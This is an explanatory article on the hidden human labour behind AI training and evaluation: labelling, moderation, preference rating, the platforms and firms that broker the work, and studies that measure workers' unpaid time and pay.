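# Hidden human labour in training and evaluating AI systems

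## The work, the workers and the firms between them

Data work is the paid or unpaid human work that produces, labels, checks or judges the data behind AI systems. Nearly all current AI uses machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In supervised learning, a very common form, each example pairs an input with the right answer, such as a photograph with the label "dog" or "other", and somebody has to supply the label. People also screen out violent or sexual material, tell developers which of a chatbot's answers are good, and check finished systems for errors. Many of these workers do not work for the company whose name is on the product.

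*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022), a study of workers in Venezuela and Argentina, defines data work as the collection, curation, classification, labelling and verification of data. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development agency GIZ, also includes content moderation. The wider definition is more practical because the same people often do both. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 81 workers, conducted with a moderators' union, in which 78 were content moderators and 18 of those also labelled data.

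### Four kinds of task

Labelling means attaching an answer to a piece of raw data. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) describes French workers who circled the tomatoes and carrots in photographs of salads. One, a teacher, worked out that the labels were for a nutrition app. Another assumed the circles were useful to someone but did not know what for.

Content moderation means deciding whether a post, image or video may stay online. At Alamo, an outsourcing firm in Buenos Aires that Miceli and Posada studied, workers reviewed marketplace content flagged by an algorithm and confirmed or corrected the algorithm's decisions. Pidoux and colleagues point out that moderators' decisions also become datasets for training automatic filters.

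Human feedback is a judgement on a model's output that the developer feeds back into training. In a common form, the preference comparison, a worker reads two chatbot answers to the same question and picks the better one. The format is older than today's chatbots. In one task from Miceli and Posada's fieldwork of 2019 to 2021, workers had to mark the better of two lists of up to eight search suggestions.

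Evaluation measures how well a system works. Tubaro and colleagues interviewed J., who spent six months checking the French version of a virtual assistant. She listened to recordings of 3 to 15 seconds, corrected mistakes in the assistant's transcripts and tagged any noises that might explain them.

Feedback differs from evaluation in how the developer uses the worker's judgement. A worker who prefers answer A to answer B makes the same click whether the developer uses it to train a reward model (a model that learns to predict such preferences and then helps to train another) or to calculate a published win rate.

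### Trainer, verifier, imitator

Tubaro and colleagues sort the work differently, by when a person steps in. Trainers work before the system exists, recording their voices or labelling images. Verifiers, like J., check a system that is already running. Imitators stand in for a system that does not yet work or does not exist. The founders of Julie Desk, a French start-up with an e-mail assistant for scheduling meetings, answered every request by hand for eight months before they had software. The software then got about 80% right, and human operators corrected the rest and approved every reply. Other firms were less open. A student told Tubaro and colleagues about an internship at a travel start-up that advertised automated recommendations but sent all the work to people in Madagascar.

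The fieldwork dates from 2017 and 2018. Comparing chatbot answers does not fit neatly into the scheme, because the worker verifies a trained model's output and the developer then trains on the verdict. Tubaro and colleagues allowed for such overlap. They also predicted from their scheme that AI will always need such workers, because somebody must check a model's outputs whatever method produced the model. This argument seems stronger for verification than for any particular labelling task, which software may take over.

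### From the developer to the worker and back

A developer who needs to know which street photographs contain a bicycle can post them on an open task platform, a website that connects clients with workers, lists small tasks and passes on the payment. The best-known was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed on 30 September 2026. Amazon first built it to find duplicates in its own catalogue, and named it after an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a human player hidden inside.

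*Amazon Mechanical Turk core concepts*, a help page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, calls the client the "requester". The requester wrote the instructions and set the reward per image and the time limit. A timer started when a worker accepted the task from a list, and if it ran out, the task became available to somebody else. Once a worker submitted an answer, the requester had 30 days to approve or reject it, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*. Workers were paid for approved answers but not for rejected ones.

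Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, requesters promised not to reject work without good cause, but Amazon disclaimed control over pay and any duty to settle disputes. The requester owned the answer as soon as the worker performed the task, and could therefore reject a label, pay nothing and still use it. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) note in *CrowdWorkSheets* that workers have no legal way to prevent this.

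*Taking A HIT* (2016) describes dealings between workers and requesters on the site as mostly anonymous. The exception disadvantaged workers, who gave the requester a name and an e-mail address when they used the site's form to query a rejection.

A comparison of two chatbot answers can take the same route, or it can go through an outsourcing firm, which employs or contracts workers to do data work for a client. More people handle it when it goes through a firm. Miceli and Posada observed the outsourcing route at Alamo for photographs of identity cards and flagged content. The steps below assume that a firm would handle chatbot answers in much the same way.

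The developer generates two answers to one prompt and sends them to the firm in a large batch. The developer and the firm agree on a price, and the firm then decides what to pay its workers. At Alamo, the firm's managers and its largest client drafted the instructions together, and team leaders took questions. A worker reads both answers and marks the better one. The firm's quality analysts or the client can send the work back. GIZ lists wage deductions, lost bonuses, unpaid overtime and dismissal among the penalties for missing performance targets. The firm knows the worker's name because it does the hiring, but the developer doesn't need it. The firm returns the batch as a file of choices, which can be used to train a model or to score one.

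Workers' doubts rarely reach the client, whether they work through a platform or a firm. Miceli and Posada found that platform workers in Venezuela could not send feedback to requesters, and that concerns at Alamo rarely got past the managers. Workers learned to guess what the client wanted, so their labels reflect those guesses as well as their own judgement. Gonzalo, who labelled hateful posts, explained that a call to throw out Latinos would not count as hateful under the requester's rules, though a Latino would see it differently, and that requesters marked answers wrong if they departed from those rules.

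### Open platforms, offices and expert recruiters

On an open platform, people work from home, pick their tasks and deal mainly with software. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), a report on that country's place in the supply chain, most workers there get their work through global sites such as Microworkers and Clickworker, as independent "work providers".

Outsourcing firms have offices, supervisors and shifts. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a study of annotation in India, reports a move from open platforms to such firms, ostensibly for better quality control. Miceli and Posada heard much the same reason, and add that clients pay these firms considerably more per piece than they would pay on a platform. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) treats the whole chain as another example of the outsourcing and offshoring seen in other global industries.

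Accounts differ on how secure office jobs are. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) describes annotation firms with full-time staff, fixed salaries and benefits. Pidoux and colleagues found much less security. Of 63 workers who gave the length of their contract, 15 had less than three months and 7 had no contract at all. But the questionnaire was distributed through the union's network, and 83% of respondents were out of work at the time. Fourteen of the 15 shortest contracts came from one firm, Sama, which is based in San Francisco and has employed many moderators in Kenya. The two accounts may differ only because they describe different firms.

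Some platforms recruit professionals for tasks that need specialist knowledge, but the evidence on this work is thin. Yang (2026), in *An AI job boom?*, draws on ten interviews with workers in China and Australia from ongoing fieldwork. People with doctorates or technical certificates could get specialised tasks at far higher pay, but such tasks were rare. Qualifications did not bring employment either. Yang found that platforms classed workers as "users" and called on them when a task matched their expertise and track record.

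In practice, these arrangements overlap. Clickworker runs an open marketplace and a managed service for large clients, and supplies workers to Microsoft's internal task platform. GIZ reports that Uber began a pilot in September 2025 that lets drivers in 12 Indian cities label data through the company.

### Piece rates and invisible labour

Fairwork, a research project that scores platforms on labour standards, reports in *Cloudwork Ratings 2025* (2025) that platforms usually pay per task and generally class workers as self-employed. Payment per accepted task is a piece rate. Workers' status as contractors determines most of their other terms of work. Mechanical Turk's workers were not entitled to holiday pay, sick leave, insurance, a pension or injury compensation from Amazon or the requester. Díaz and colleagues note that the US federal minimum wage does not cover independent contractors.

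A piece rate tells a worker little about hourly earnings, which depend on how much work the requester accepts and on how long everything takes:

hourly earnings = (piece rate × accepted tasks) ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

Suppose a worker labels 100 images in half an hour at 5 cents each, which looks like $10 an hour. If the requester rejects ten of the images, and finding the task took ten minutes, the worker has made $4.50 in forty minutes, or $6.75 an hour. The ten minutes of searching are invisible labour, meaning unpaid activity that a worker must do to get, keep or be paid for paid work. Reading instructions and taking unpaid qualification tests also count, as does unpaid overtime in an office. The next section covers the results of researchers' attempts to measure these hours on task platforms.

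Ghost work, a related but distinct idea, is the title of a 2019 book by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri. According to Rahman and Sultana's summary of the term in *Digital Labor* (2025), a ghost worker is someone whose labour a digital system cannot do without but whom the system's users never see. A salaried moderator can therefore be a ghost worker even if all their hours are paid.

### What keeps the work out of sight

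Subcontracting is a large part of why this labour is hidden. Pidoux and colleagues traced 17 firms with the help of union members, who explained that some describe their business only as call-centre services. A "customer service representative" at such a firm may label data, moderate posts and answer customers in the same job. It can also be hard to identify the employer, and some respondents listed both an outsourcing firm and a social media company. At a consultation on Africa for the GIZ report, participants described layers of subcontractors that left workers unsure who was responsible for their wages or complaints.

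In the African survey, 42 of 63 respondents counted confidentiality agreements among the problems of the job. These agreements also bind managers. One Alamo manager had to persuade workers to photograph their own and their relatives' identity cards "without revealing too much of the client's idea". Tubaro and colleagues think sellers of AI have their own motive for discretion, because customers may feel cheated if they learn that a supposedly automatic product relies on people, and may object to strangers hearing their recordings.

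Researchers also say little about the workers, though no contract obliges them to keep quiet. Díaz and colleagues conclude from a review of the literature that dataset builders record little about who their annotators are, and tend to choose them by quality scores as if they were interchangeable. They do not say how many papers this applies to. They propose that dataset builders publicly answer a set of questions, including how they selected workers and which platform they used. Without such a record, someone who reads that a model scored 90% on a test may be unable to find out whose answers counted as correct.

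### How many people do this work

Nobody knows precisely how many people do data work for AI. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* estimates that there are 154 to 435 million online gig workers of all kinds, a figure that readers can easily mistake for a count of AI data workers when it appears in an article about AI. *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (Casilli, 2023) notes that the figure includes freelancing as well as micro-tasks, so it also counts translators and web designers.

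The two ends of the range measure different things. For the lower one, the World Bank team collected the number of registered workers at about 60% of platforms, estimated the rest from web traffic, and divided the total by 1.83, the average number of platforms on which a worker registers. Many people register but never work, so the team's estimate of active workers is far lower, at 52 million in the body of the chapter and 60 million in its conclusion.

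The upper figure is based on an online survey shown to people who had mistyped a web address or followed a dead link. In 17 countries, 7,015 people completed it, and 956 of them had done some online gig work in the past year. The team scaled up these results using internet use and web traffic to estimate 412.5 million workers outside North America, then added about 22 million from an older study. About 106 million of the 412.5 million worked under ten hours a week and earned less than a quarter of their income from this work. The team also checked its method against labour force data for Vietnam and the Philippines. With these occasional workers included, the survey estimates were more than four times as high as the labour force figures.

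Data work is probably a small part of online gig work. Fairwork reports that of 283 web-based platforms the International Labour Organization mapped in 2021, 46 dealt in microtasks and 181 in freelance work. But freelance sites also carry AI tasks, and the World Bank's definition of online gig work excludes staff at outsourcing firms, such as a moderator employed by one in Nairobi. Pidoux and colleagues know of no official statistics on data workers in Africa.

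## How studies measure unpaid time on task platforms

Mechanical Turk did not supply data on its workers' unpaid time, so researchers had to collect their own. Some asked workers to estimate their hours in a survey. Others had workers install a browser plugin that logged what they did on the site. The logs are more precise, but researchers can calculate quite different hourly wages from the same log, depending on what they count as working time.

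### From clicks to an hourly wage

Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, analysed 3.8 million tasks that 2,676 workers logged between September 2014 and January 2017. The workers had chosen to install a plugin called Crowd Workers, which showed them what tasks paid per hour. The plugin recorded each task's reward, when the worker accepted the task, and when they submitted or "returned" it (gave it up). Half the workers logged 128 tasks or fewer, and one logged 107,432.

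The simplest way to calculate an hourly wage is to divide a task's reward by the time between acceptance and submission. This can make the wage look too low, because workers often accepted several tasks at once to stop others from taking them, then did them one by one. If a worker accepts two tasks at noon and submits one at 12:01 and the other at 12:02, the intervals add up to three minutes although only two have passed. The calculation can also make the wage look too high, because it leaves out time spent finding the next task.

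Hara and colleagues therefore grouped neighbouring tasks into sessions. A task joins the current session if the worker accepts it within a set time of submitting the one before. They tried two limits. With a limit of zero, only overlapping tasks share a session. With a limit of one minute, short pauses between tasks count as work too. They picked one minute because longer limits did little more to reduce the number of sessions. The wage for a session is then

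hourly wage = total reward ÷ (last submission − first acceptance)

with the time in hours.

Suppose a worker does three tasks at 10 cents each. The first runs from 10:00:00 to 10:02:00. After searching for 40 seconds, the worker does the second from 10:02:40 to 10:04:40. The third starts 20 seconds later and ends at 10:06:00. Counting only time on tasks, the worker earns 30 cents in five minutes, or $3.60 an hour. Both gaps are under a minute, so the three tasks form one six-minute session, and the wage drops to $3.00 an hour. If the requester rejects the second task, the worker earns 20 cents for the same six minutes, or $2.00 an hour.

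Hara and colleagues could seldom take that last step because the plugin recorded whether the requester approved or rejected the work for only 29.6% of tasks. They did set the reward to zero when a worker returned a task. Their method also leaves out long searches. If the worker in the example had needed two minutes to find the second task, the first session would have ended at 10:02:00 and the search would not have counted.

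### One log, several wages

The median wage depends on how Hara and colleagues measured time and whether they took the median over tasks and sessions or over workers.

| What counts as working time | Median per task or session | Median per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's own interval | $2.54 | $1.77 |
| Overlapping tasks merged, gaps left out | $3.18 | $2.11 |
| Gaps of up to a minute included | $1.77 | $1.99 |

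Counting the short gaps as working time seems to cut the median wage per session by 44%, from $3.18 to $1.77, but it cuts the median wage per worker by only 6%, from $2.11 to $1.99. The per-worker figure is the better guide to how much the gaps lower pay. Each worker's wage is the average of their session wages weighted by length, which equals their total reward divided by their total session time. Counting the gaps can lower this wage only by increasing the total time, and the gaps added just 4,603 hours to 98,427.

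The median session wage fell much further, probably because tasks were now grouped into fewer sessions. The one-minute limit reduced the number of sessions from 2.56 million, nearly all of them single tasks, to 635,198. Someone who does a hundred quick and fairly well-paid tasks in a row contributes a hundred values to the first median but only one to the second. Isolated tasks, including abandoned ones, therefore carry more weight in the second median.

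The per-worker and per-session columns are easy to mix up because $1.77 appears in both. The paper's introduction combines them when it gives the median as $1.77, which is the per-worker figure, and then as $3.18 if unpaid work is ignored, which is the per-session figure. Part of that difference comes from switching units.

Pay was very low on all of these measures. Only 111 workers, about 4%, averaged more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, and half of those had logged a dozen tasks or fewer.

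Yet Hara and colleagues also found that requesters paid $11.58 an hour on average. This average gives every requester the same weight, although 3,667 of them posted only one task each and one posted 405,709. If nine requesters each posted one task at $12 an hour and a tenth posted 991 tasks of the same length at $2, the average requester would pay $11 an hour, but the average task would pay $2.09. The $11.58 also excludes returned tasks. Some very high values raise it too, and the median requester paid $4.57.

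Much of the low-paid bulk work was transcription. Hara and colleagues matched 313,559 tasks to the phrase "transcribe data", and these paid a median of $1.24 an hour. Nearly 50,000 video evaluation tasks paid a median of $10.30 an hour, but the log does not show which workers could get them.

### Returned, rejected and in between

Hara and colleagues estimate that workers lost 45,778 hours on returned tasks, ten times the 4,603 hours lost in short gaps. This estimate is best read as an upper limit. To remove cases where a worker had stepped away or used a script, they dropped the longest and shortest 5% of submitted tasks, but they did not trim the returned ones. Half of all returned tasks lasted under half a minute, while the mean was over six minutes, so a small number of very long ones account for most of the hours. Some of that time also overlaps with other tasks. All the intervals together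 total 143,981 hours, but only 98,427 once overlapping tasks are merged. Returns may still be the largest loss.

Rejected tasks took up only 240 hours among the minority of tasks whose outcome is known. If the rest followed the same pattern, the total would still be only about 700 hours. Rejection looks much worse in surveys, such as one cited by Díaz and colleagues in which 94% of workers had had work rejected or gone unpaid. The two findings are compatible because requesters rejected 0.6% of the tasks with a known outcome, and at that rate a worker who does 1,300 tasks, the average in the log, can expect about eight rejections. A low approval rate could also shut a worker out of other tasks, a harm that the hours don't measure. Hara and colleagues suggest that workers may have returned tasks they were unsure about to protect their rate, in which case the risk of rejection accounts for some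 of the time lost on returned tasks.

### A closer look at the unpaid minutes

For *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021) built a plugin to find out what workers did between tasks. It detected which Mechanical Turk page was open and counted time there only while the worker moved the mouse, scrolled, clicked or typed. A hundred workers, mostly in India and the United States, used it for a week and completed 40,903 tasks. Their median wage was $3.76 an hour counting only paid work and $2.83 counting invisible labour as well.

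The abstract puts invisible labour at 33% of workers' time, which does not fit those wages. For any one worker,

wage over all time = wage over paid time × (1 − unpaid share)

and an unpaid share of 33% would bring $3.76 down to $2.52. A fall to $2.83 implies a share of about 25%. Put another way, $2.83 is what remains if unpaid time equals 33% of *paid* time, since $3.76 ÷ 1.33 = $2.83.

The paper's results report unpaid time as a share of all working time. The median worker spent 67 minutes a day on tasks and 33 minutes on invisible labour, which is 33% of the total. The paper's comparison of different groups of workers also divides unpaid time by paid and unpaid time together. Medians need not fit the formula exactly, because the worker with the median wage may not have the median unpaid share. But dividing the wage for paid time by 1.33 gives the published wage to the cent, so an error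 in the denominator seems more likely. The paper's time figures point to a wage nearer $2.50.

Toxtli and colleagues also cite Hara's $3.18 an hour as a sign that the two plugins roughly agree. The units differ again, because $3.18 is a median over sessions and their own $3.76 is a median over workers. The closest per-worker figure in Hara's study is $2.11, which includes time on returned tasks. Toxtli and colleagues count that time as unpaid.

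They sorted the unpaid time into 14 activities, of which these took the most time at the median:

| Unpaid activity | Median minutes a day | Mean minutes a day | Workers who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on tasks that timed out | 4.5 | 32.3 | 37% |
| Starting tasks and returning them | 4.2 | 11.2 | 92% |
| Checking the worker dashboard | 2.8 | 10.6 | 97% |
| Messaging requesters | 1.9 | 2.4 | 51% |
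| Watching requesters' profiles for new tasks | 1.1 | 15.0 | 69% |
| Searching the full list of tasks | 0.9 | 3.6 | 96% |
| Managing accepted tasks | 0.7 | 3.2 | 93% |
| Previewing tasks | 0.6 | 1.5 | 66% |
| Searching with filters | 0.5 | 3.9 | 46% |
| Viewing earnings | 0.5 | 0.9 | 85% |

Searching took less time than you might expect. The top two activities were work on actual tasks that earned nothing. Workers who lost the most time to time-outs tended to have accepted many tasks at once to reserve them, then been unable to finish them all. The abstract names "managing payments" as the largest kind of invisible labour, but the paper includes time-outs in that category, so readers may think workers spent the time checking their balance when much of it went on unpaid tasks.

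The exact minutes may be unreliable. The paper reports a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes for time-outs, but the mean and median differ by almost 28 minutes. This is impossible, because a mean and a median can't be more than one standard deviation apart. The ranking also depends on whether activities are compared by median or mean time. "Hypervigilance", which is Toxtli and colleagues' term for searching, profile-watching and similar activities, comes second to payments by median time (11 minutes against 13) but first by mean time (28 against 14). A few workers spent hours waiting for good tasks to appear, which raised the mean.

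Unpaid time varied a good deal between workers. It made up 20% of working time for the 21 people with Amazon's "Masters" qualification and 43% for the other 79. Experience might explain the gap, as might better tools, which more of the Masters used. The unpaid share was 23% in the United States and 45% in India, but with so few workers, the difference in unpaid minutes was not statistically significant.

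### Survey estimates on one scale

Surveys reach far more people, but some report unpaid time as minutes per paid hour and others as a share of the working week. If a worker spends *u* unpaid minutes for every paid hour, the unpaid share is *u* ÷ (60 + *u*), so 30 unpaid minutes per paid hour is a share of 33%, not 50%.

*Digital Labour Platforms* (Berg, 2018), written for the International Labour Organization (ILO), reports the largest survey, which covered 3,500 workers in 75 countries on five microtask platforms, including Mechanical Turk. A VoxEU column gives the survey's average as 20 minutes of unpaid work "every hour", which could mean a third of all working time or 20 minutes on top of each paid hour. Pay figures reported by Gizmodo fit the second reading, in which a quarter of working time is unpaid. Average pay was $4.43 an hour, or $3.31 when unpaid time was counted. If a third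 of working time had been unpaid, the lower figure would have been about $2.95.

Díaz and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Berg that found 18 unpaid minutes per paid hour. Fairwork (2023) surveyed 250 workers on microtask platforms, who averaged 23 hours and 30 minutes a week, of which 6 hours and 18 minutes were unpaid. They earned $2.15 an hour for all hours worked, or about $2.92 per paid hour. *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, an article by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, cites an unnamed 2022 study of workers in the Global South that found 7.8 unpaid hours in a 22.7-hour week. For comparison, slides by Uma Rani of the ILO report that freelancers do 8 hours of unpaid work a week, about 28% of their working time.

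| Estimate | Unpaid minutes per paid hour | Unpaid share of all working time |
|---|---|---|
| Berg's earlier survey, cited by Díaz and colleagues | 18 | 23% |
| ILO survey, reported by Berg | 20 | 25% |
| Microtask workers, Fairwork | 22 | 27% |
| Online freelancers, Rani | 23 | 28% |
| 2022 study quoted by AlgorithmWatch | 32 | 34% |
| Plugin of Toxtli and colleagues, from median wages | 20 | 25% |
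| The same plugin, from median daily minutes | 30 | 33% |

On this scale, the estimates are fairly close. Workers were unpaid for roughly a quarter to a third of their working time, so their real hourly pay was about 67% to 75% of the rate for paid time alone. Hara's figure of 4.5% of session time does not belong in the table because it counts only short gaps and leaves out longer searches and returned tasks.

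A weekly count of unpaid hours is harder to interpret than the unpaid share of working time, because a worker with longer hours overall can have more unpaid hours but a smaller unpaid share. Fairwork (2022) reported more than 8.5 unpaid hours a week, compared with 6 hours and 18 minutes the following year. The two figures may not be comparable, because the 2022 list of unpaid activities included building profiles and entering competitions, so many of the respondents were probably freelancers.

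### Volunteers, idle time and memory

None of these studies drew a random sample of workers. Hara and colleagues note that very experienced workers may have had no interest in their plugin. Because the plugin displayed hourly pay, it may also have attracted people who were unhappy with their pay, or led its users to choose better tasks. Toxtli and colleagues recruited partly from mailing lists of people who had taken part in their earlier studies, and paid each participant $10. Fairwork sampled up to 60 workers per global platform, spread fairly evenly across continents, and says its survey does not aim to be representative. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results.

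The two plugins treated idle time differently. Hara's did not record mouse movements or keystrokes, so if a worker accepted a task and then went to make lunch, it logged the break as working time, which lowers the measured wage. Toxtli and colleagues' plugin required signs of activity, which avoids this problem but may miss time a worker spends reading a long page without touching the mouse or keyboard.

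Toxtli and colleagues also left out some activities on purpose. Researchers disagree about whether reading instructions and taking breaks are part of paid work, so they counted these activities as neither paid nor unpaid. Their plugin tracked pages on Mechanical Turk but not the forums where workers warn each other about bad requesters, which the ILO survey did include. They therefore describe their estimate of invisible labour as a lower bound. This is reasonable given the activities they excluded, but it does not resolve the conflict between their wage and time figures.

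Surveys can cover everything a worker remembers, but workers can misremember. Before installing the plugin, Toxtli's participants guessed that they spent a median of two hours a day on invisible labour, almost four times the logged median of 33 minutes. The paper also groups workers by how they felt about their unpaid hours, and in that comparison the guesses are only a fifth to a third higher than the logged time. But the logged medians for these groups run from 56 minutes to well over two hours, which is hard to reconcile with 33 minutes for the whole sample. Workers seem to overestimate their unpaid time, but it is unclear by how much. If the ILO's respondents overstated their unpaid time by a third and reported their paid time correctly, their 20 unpaid minutes would really be 15, and the unpaid share would be 20% instead of 25%.

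People seem to remember earnings better, at least on average. In *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, Adamo and Cantarella (2026) asked 1,377 British workers on Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants, to recall their tasks and earnings for a recent week and then look up the platform's record of it. The workers recalled an average of 14.1 tasks and £23.26, while the records showed 13.4 tasks and £22.01. However, individual errors can cancel out in an average, and Prolific's records did not include working hours, so recall of hours could not be checked against them.

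### No recent logs

The dollar figures in these studies are old. Most of Hara's data dates from late 2015 to late 2016, Toxtli and colleagues published theirs in 2021, and Mechanical Turk has since closed. The median of $2 an hour comes from one platform a decade ago, so it is weak evidence of what someone who compares chatbot answers earns now. The unpaid share of working time may have changed less, since piece rates still leave searching and waiting unpaid, but nobody seems to have tested this guess. No log of unpaid time on a task platform appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

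The newer evidence comes mostly from questionnaires and interviews. A 2025 questionnaire from WageIndicator, which runs pay surveys, asks platform workers in detail about their unpaid activities and wages. AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than 50 workers, nearly all of whom trained language models. One of them, a student in Brighton, had spent about 36 paid hours and 12 unpaid training hours on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Unpaid time made up 25% of his total, close to the ILO's average, but he is only one worker, and his unpaid hours went to project training, which barely features in the older logs.

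Adamo and Cantarella's survey comes closest to a current measurement, though they designed it to study how workers respond to changes in pay. The workers who checked their records reported an average of 9.45 hours of work in the week, a figure that seems to include searching and waiting. With logged earnings of £22.01, this comes to about £2.33 an hour. At Prolific's minimum rate of £6 an hour, £22.01 would pay for less than four hours. Unpaid time could explain the remaining hours, but so could studies that ran longer than planned or a few very high estimates, since the reported hours varied enormously. As a partial check on those hours, Adamo and Cantarella had workers report the time their phones had logged on social media, and subtracted it from the 168 hours in a week.

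## What labelling and feedback workers are paid, and how the rate is set

People who call data workers underpaid may mean that the workers earn less than the legal minimum wage, less than it costs to live, or less than their work is worth to the client. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a worker in a poor country can earn more than the local minimum for labels worth ten times that pay to the client, while someone in an expensive city can earn twice the minimum and still not cover the rent.

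To compare pay with the legal minimum, you need to know which law applies and count all the hours worked, including unpaid ones. Whether someone earns a living wage depends on local prices, household size and any other income. The value of the work is the hardest to establish, because few people outside the buying company know what a label or a rating is worth to it. In most studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers ask workers about pay and hardship, so the results are mainly evidence about the legal minimum and living wages.

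### Raters and AI trainers in the United States

The most detailed recent US figures come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union-Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Their jobs included rating search results, writing prompts and grading chatbot answers.

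Survey respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and had a median of 29 paid hours a week. AWU-CWA and TechEquity multiply these to get $22,620 a year. That figure is better treated as an illustration than as a typical income, because it combines two separate medians and assumes 52 weeks of work. More than half of respondents also had at least one other job.

| Status | Share of respondents | Median hourly pay |
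|---|---|---|
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

The contractors' median comes from only 21 people, and the overall median from 137. Contractors also lack employees' legal protections, so their $20.50 is worth less than the same rate would be to an employee.

Of the respondents, 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. A worker with the median 29 hours a week at the median $15 an hour would earn $435. Adding three unpaid hours of waiting would lower the hourly rate to $13.59, and adding eight would lower it to $11.76. Unpaid waiting would then make up 9% or 22% of working time, less than the unpaid quarter to a third in the studies of task platforms.

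Some respondents were unpaid for tests and training as well as for waiting. Of all respondents, 53% said they got nothing for taking qualification tests and 26% nothing for training. Unpaid training was much more common among contractors (56%) than among full-time employees (10%). Vendors had suspended 31% of respondents at some point, and 88% of those went without pay during the suspension.

The median worker would have to work about 31 unpaid hours a week, on top of the 29 paid ones, to average less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. State minimums are much closer to what workers earn. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for Telus in Missouri, earned $14 an hour when the state minimum was $13.75. If he worked the median 29 hours, about half an hour of unpaid work a week would bring his average below the minimum. Whether waiting counts as working time is a separate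 legal question.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that 16 of the 22 respondents who had worked out their effective hourly pay (73%) believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period. The sample is small, and people who suspect they are earning too little have more reason to do the calculation. The finding is therefore decent evidence that some US data workers earn less than the minimum wage at times, but poor evidence of how many do.

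A quarter of the survey's respondents relied on public assistance, 22% had been homeless because they could not afford housing, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer. An income of $22,620 is above the 2025 federal poverty guideline for a household of two ($21,150) but below the guideline for three ($26,650), and a living wage is normally well above the poverty line. Low hourly pay is only part of the problem, since many respondents could not get a full week of paid work.

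TechEquity and AWU-CWA tested the questionnaire for their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* on union members, posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. They told potential respondents that the results would support organisations "working to build worker power". People with grievances were probably more likely to respond, which could inflate the figures for hardship and dissatisfaction. I expect less distortion in the hourly rates, because a rater's grievances don't change their pay, but a different mix of vendors among respondents could still change the median.

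### What a Fairwork score means

For its 2025 ratings, Fairwork gave 16 platforms a score out of ten, with up to two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A platform can get the second point in a category only if it has the first. Fairwork's researchers read contracts and policies, questioned managers, and surveyed 776 workers in 100 countries between February 2024 and January 2025.

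For the first pay point, a platform must ensure that workers get paid on time for all completed work. For the second, the vast majority of workers on piece rates must earn at least their local minimum wage after costs, and the platform must give them a reasonable estimate of how long each task takes. Seven platforms got the first point and four got the second. None of those four (ComeUp, Elharefa, Terawork and Translated) specialises in data work. The platforms better known for data work or research tasks did worse:

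| Platform | Total score | Point for paying for all work | Point for local minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 | Yes | No |
| Appen | 3 | No | No |
| Remotasks | 2 | No | No |
| Clickworker | 1 | Yes | No |
| Microworkers | 0 | No | No |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 0 | No | No |

A "No" in the table means that Fairwork did not award the point, not that it found a breach. Fairwork awards points only when it has clear evidence, and a platform that refuses to talk to its researchers has fewer chances to provide it. Appen, a large data-work company, provided evidence of a minimum-wage policy but could not get the second pay point because it lacked the first. Its missing second point therefore does not show whether its workers earn the minimum wage.

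A high score can overstate how well a platform treats its workers. The score of Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance platform, rose from 1 to 8 after it made 14 changes to its terms in discussions with Fairwork. The new terms include a minimum-wage rule, but Fairwork cautions that someone still has to check how the company applies it.

In Fairwork's worker survey, 31.2% of respondents had at some point not been paid, 38% had been paid late, and only 35% felt secure about their platform earnings all or most of the time. These figures are only a rough guide to how AI data workers are paid, and 31.2% can't be taken as the proportion who have gone unpaid. The respondents also included translators and designers. Fairwork sampled up to 70 workers on each global platform and at least 30 on each regional one, so small platforms carry far more weight than they do in the real workforce.

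### Annotators in other countries

Hourly pay outside the United States can be far lower. Fairwork describes Alejandra, a social science graduate in Peru who worked on Appen tasks for six to nine hours a day, including unpaid training and tests. She aimed to make $10 to $15 a day, or between $1.10 and $2.50 an hour. Over 22 working days, that would have come to $220 to $330, roughly Peru's basic monthly salary. But on some days she made only $1 or $3. She also received alerts about tasks that had gone by the time she opened the site. In September 2024, she found that her account on a client's platform had been deactivated, a day after she earned $30, the most she could make in a day. Four months into an investigation, she still did not know why.

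Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, surveyed 30 annotators in Latin America between May and August 2025, recruiting them through online communities and word of mouth. Half said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently, and 71.4% had two or more jobs. Women most often complained of low pay and a lack of benefits. The sample is very small, and fewer people answered some questions. For example, Mushro reports that 68.8% of respondents were women, which is 11 out of 16 and does not match any whole number out of 30. Mushro is affiliated with Sapien AI, an annotation firm, so she knows the business but also has a commercial interest in it.

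*'Ghostcrafting AI'* (Rahman and Sultana, 2025) is based on eight months of observation at training centres in Bangladesh and interviews with 34 people, 15 of whom did data annotation. Participants considered platform work a prestigious technology job but described the pay as exploitative and unreliable. Some also had costs that an hourly rate does not show, such as computer rental in cyber-cafés and overpriced certificates. Most participants also did other freelance work, so the study is better evidence of how people experience platform work than of what annotation pays.

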